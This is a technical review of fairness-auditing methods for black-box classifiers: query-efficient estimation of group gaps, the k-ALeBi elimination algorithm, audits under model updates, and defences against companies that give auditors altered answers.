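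The number of queries saved depends on how complicated the family of classifiers is. For linear classifiers with d features, and groups whose features follow normal distributions, the minimum number of queries is about the smaller of d and 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Yan and Zhang's method finds where the decision boundary crosses each feature's axis and calculates the rates from the crossing points. With ten features, it estimates the gap to within 0.01 with about 560 queries, compared with 175,000 for sampling. However, to look for distant crossing points, it queries applicants up to 31,000 standard deviations from the average. A real system might reject such an input, and the company would notice it.

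Knowing the family of classifiers helps little if the family is rich. A common measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the family can give every possible combination of answers. Yan and Zhang show that when the VC dimension is far above 1/ε² (400 for an accuracy ε of 0.05), there are some populations and classifiers for which no method does much better than sampling. Most neural networks have VC dimensions this large.

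### Comparing people from different groups

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to learn only the differences in treatment between groups. In each query, the auditor names one person from every group, and the company returns only the differences between its decisions about them. For a man and a woman in the job-offer example, the answer is 1 if only the man gets an offer, −1 if only the woman does, and 0 if the decisions match. As long as each person is a random member of their group, the average answer is the men's offer rate minus the women's, 0.133, no matter how the auditor pairs people up.

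An answer of 0 doesn't reveal whether both people got an offer or neither did, which makes the classifier harder to copy. Any other answer reveals both decisions. With four groups, if everyone has an even chance of an offer, seven answers in eight reveal all four decisions, so this protection weakens as the number of groups grows.

Their algorithm, k-ALeBi, works by elimination:

1. Start with every pattern of differences that the known family could produce. Ajarra and Basu call these patterns bias probes.
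2. Draw one random person from each group.
3. If all the remaining patterns predict the same answer, skip the query. Otherwise, send it to the company and discard the patterns that predicted wrongly.
4. After a set number of draws, pick any remaining pattern and calculate the gap from it.

Elimination needs few draws because a single wrong prediction permanently rules out a pattern. A pattern that is wrong on about 1% of draws has only a 5% chance of surviving 300 of them, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In general, the number of draws grows as 1/ε, where ε is the share of draws that the final pattern may get wrong. Plain sampling takes 1/ε² draws because no single answer is decisive and the auditor has to average out random variation.

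Here is the difference for two groups, a family of a million classifiers and Δ = 0.05, counting each person as one query. The elimination figures include queries that the algorithm could skip. They also allow for the gap being off by 2ε when a pattern is wrong about a share ε of draws, which can happen if the pattern has −1 where the correct value is 1.

| Accuracy of the gap | Sampling | Elimination |
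|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,754 | 674 |
| 0.02 | 43,822 | 3,364 |
| 0.002 | 4.4 million | 33,624 |

### The star number and the Daniely-Shwartz dimension

Most families are infinite, so Ajarra and Basu use two other measures of size. One is the Daniely-Shwartz (DS) dimension, the largest number of draws for which there is a set of answer patterns where each pattern has, for every draw, another pattern in the set that differs from it only on that draw. If the true pattern is in this set, an auditor who leaves out one draw can't determine its answer from the others.

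The inter-group star number, s, is defined relative to a single central pattern. It is the largest number of draws such that, for each draw, some alternative pattern differs from the central one on that draw and no other. To be certain that the central pattern is the true one, the auditor has to query all of these draws.

Imagine 1,000 fixed pairs of a woman and a man, and a classifier that either refuses everybody or accepts exactly one woman. The star number is 1,000, because each pair could contain the exception, but DS is only 1. An auditor who needs certainty may have to check all 1,000 pairs. If the pairs are equally common and she can tolerate an error of 1%, she doesn't have to check any. (The paper prints the relation between the two measures backwards. Its proof shows that the star number is at least as large as DS, as in this example.)

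Leaving out constants and the dependence on Δ, Ajarra and Basu prove that any method needs at least

max( DS, min(s, 1/ε) )

queries in the worst case. Their upper bound starts from the number of draws,

n = (DS + ln(4/Δ)) / ε

The number of queries is at most about n or about 1.7 × s × ln(2.7n/s), whichever is smaller. When s and DS are both 3, an ε of 0.01 requires about 740 draws but only about 40 queries. Reducing ε to 0.001 requires ten times as many draws but only about ten more queries.

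Star numbers that small are unusual. Ajarra and Basu get a star number of 3 for linear classifiers with two features and a boundary through the origin, but only if the auditor pairs each person with someone whose features are theirs rotated by a quarter turn. With unrestricted pairs, the star number is infinite. The auditor could then pair a person with someone at the opposite point, and since the classifier accepts exactly one of the two, the comparison reveals the decision. Learning the comparisons is then as hard as learning the classifier. Ajarra and Basu state in a corollary that the method works only when the star number is finite, but this contradicts the upper bound, which still allows n queries. With unrestricted pairs, the number of queries therefore grows as 1/ε rather than log(1/ε).

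Even 1/ε depends on strong assumptions. The auditor has to know a family that contains the company's classifier, and the family's DS must be well below 1/ε, or plain sampling will need fewer queries. The company must answer truthfully, and the same person must always get the same decision. If the classifier is partly random, one unusual answer could eliminate the correct pattern. Of these assumptions, plain sampling needs only truthful answers.

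More groups still mean more work, because each query includes a person from every group. With 1,024 compound groups, the company would have to make 1,024 decisions to answer one query.

### How k-ALeBi performed

Ajarra and Basu tested k-ALeBi on linear classifiers, random forests and neural networks. They used two groups on the COMPAS reoffending data and on school-performance data, and four groups on German credit data. After 1,000 queries, k-ALeBi generally had a much smaller error than direct sampling, and it usually did better than a method that reconstructs the whole classifier from individual decisions and then measures the copy. Reconstruction sometimes had essentially no error, when the true classifier was on its finite list of candidates.

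They also compared k-ALeBi with Yan and Zhang's method on linear classifiers with two groups. On COMPAS, the average error was 0.000021 for k-ALeBi and 0.000046 for Yan and Zhang's method. COMPAS has several thousand records, so changing one decision would move a group's rate by more than 0.0001. Average errors below that suggest both methods had identified the classifier almost exactly, which was possible because they were given its family. On the school data, k-ALeBi's error was 0.0069, also lower than that of Yan and Zhang's method.

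### Fewer queries, more computing

A method that saves queries can still be slow, because the auditor's computer has to work out which answers the earlier ones imply. For example, there are 10 billion candidate linear classifiers with ten features if each weight has ten possible values. Elimination needs few extra queries for a list this long, because the number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For ε = 0.01, it needs about 1,700 draws for a million candidates and 2,600 for 10 billion. But at a million classifier runs a second, checking the first man and woman against the whole list would take over five hours.

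Sampling has the opposite problem. It may need hundreds of thousands of answers, but the auditor's computer only has to count them.

Yan and Zhang's practical method avoids going through the whole list by repeatedly using a search program to find the remaining classifiers with the largest and smallest gaps. These searches can be slow for rich families of classifiers, and the guarantee covers the number of queries to the company, not the time spent searching. Ajarra and Basu name the processor they used for k-ALeBi but give no running times, so their results don't show whether the saving in queries is worth the extra computing.

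### When the company updates its classifier

An audit can become inaccurate as soon as the company changes its classifier. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within ε for every classifier in the family that agrees with the answers already given. This can take far more queries than measuring the current gap. In one of their examples, the company refuses every man, and the family allows any combination of answers for the women. If there are 10,000 women, about 24 random queries are enough to estimate their acceptance rate to within 0.25 with 90% confidence. A manipulation-proof audit may need at least 5,000, because the company could later reverse its decision on every woman the auditor hadn't asked about.

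Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that such an audit fixes so many answers that the company can hardly change its classifier. They let the company switch families, for example from linear classifiers to neural networks, as long as the gap stays the same. The company tells the auditor the new family, and she looks for members of it whose gap matches the old one, without needing to know the old family.

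Their main bound counts people from the smaller of two groups, instead of the total. It applies once the auditor has at least

(4/ε²) × ln(1/(1 − α))

people from each group, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.05 and α = 0.5, that is about 1,110 people. But this is only the condition for using the bound. The chance that the measured gap is off by more than ε for any model in the new family is then at most

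(P/α) × e^(−nε²/16)

where n is the number of people from the smaller group, and P counts the different ways in which the family could treat a sample. (The paper prints α where its proof gives 1/α.) Even if P were 1, getting this chance below 5% would take about 23,600 people from each group.

For a finite family of F models, the paper's required sample is about (18/ε²) × ln(8F/Δ) people, or 86,000 for 1,000 models. For an infinite family, the required sample grows as the family's "SP dimension" divided by ε². This dimension counts only differences in how the family can treat the two groups and is never larger than the VC dimension.

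The auditor doesn't have to query the company about most of these people. She can run the candidate models herself, so she needs the company's answers only to measure the old gap, which takes about 3,500 people from each group with plain sampling. The paper also proves that families with infinite VC dimension are not auditable. This result is about finding a suitable replacement, so sampling can still measure the gap of whichever classifier the company is using.

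In the experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 samples, the error in the gap was 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the school data, and the reported running times were under 2 milliseconds.

### When the company adapts its answers to the audit

A company can also give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives its customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of adverts. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

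Passing a fairness audit this way takes few false answers. The company has to alter at least

(gap − tolerance) × number of people in the smaller group

With 200 people from each of two groups, altering two answers is enough to hide an excess of 0.01. The job-offer classifier has a gap of 0.133 and could meet a tolerance of 0.05 by changing 17 women's refusals to offers.

The auditor may catch this if she already knows some of the true answers, perhaps because she applied as an ordinary customer. If she includes k such cases among n queries, and the company alters m answers, the chance that she catches it is

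1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a test case. With five test cases and q = 0.8, she would catch the 17 altered answers only 16% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the sample from the company. The company first labels a large set of candidates and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a random part of the set through private information retrieval, a form of encryption that lets her look up records without the company learning which ones. The company therefore can't alter only the answers she will read. Each lookup takes about 1 millisecond for a database that could hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds for one of 8 gigabytes.

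They calculate that this often makes detection about twice as likely. The calculation assumes that the company wants to hide half of its gap, and it adds a safety margin in case the auditor's sample is unlucky. In all seven of their test settings, the margin is larger than the tolerance, so the formula gives a target gap below zero, which is impossible. If the company removed its whole gap instead, it would alter twice as many answers as it would to hide half, which would explain the doubling. For race in COMPAS, the share of altered answers rises from 2.8% to 5.6%. With 20 test cases and q = 0.8, the chance of detection rises from 37% to 60%.

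The formula also gives enough alterations to pass reliably, not the smallest number that might work. A company that hid only half of its gap across the candidates would still pass about half the time, and it would alter no larger a share of its answers than in an ordinary audit. Hiding the sample is therefore most effective against a company that needs to be sure of passing. Hiding the sample also does little when one group is small. In a dataset of online hate speech where the smaller group made up 8%, removing the whole gap would take 25 alterations among 36,450 answers, and 50 test cases would detect this about 3% of the time.

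The defence also assumes that a regulator can impose the procedure and that both sides can agree on the candidates. Godinot and colleagues list other defences that rely on different assumptions: audits in which the auditor has prior knowledge that the company can't guess, cryptographic proofs that need the company's cooperation and may take a lot of computing, and secure hardware whose manufacturer everyone has to trust.

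Ajarra and Basu adapt k-ALeBi to dishonest companies. The auditor replaces each query with many similar ones and takes the most common answer. This version assumes that each answer is false with a probability below one half, whatever came before, and that similar people nearly always get the same honest answer. When 40% of answers on COMPAS were open to attack, the error of this version rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error of reconstruction rose from zero to 0.074. However, the guarantee doesn't cover this result, because the paper's formula requires at least 377 similar queries for each original one at that level of attack, and the experiment drew them from sets of only 256.

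A company that lies consistently would defeat this method. If it falsely reports an offer for every woman with a certain kind of record, the most common answer among similar women is also false. The auditor needs true answers from outside the audit to expose the lie.
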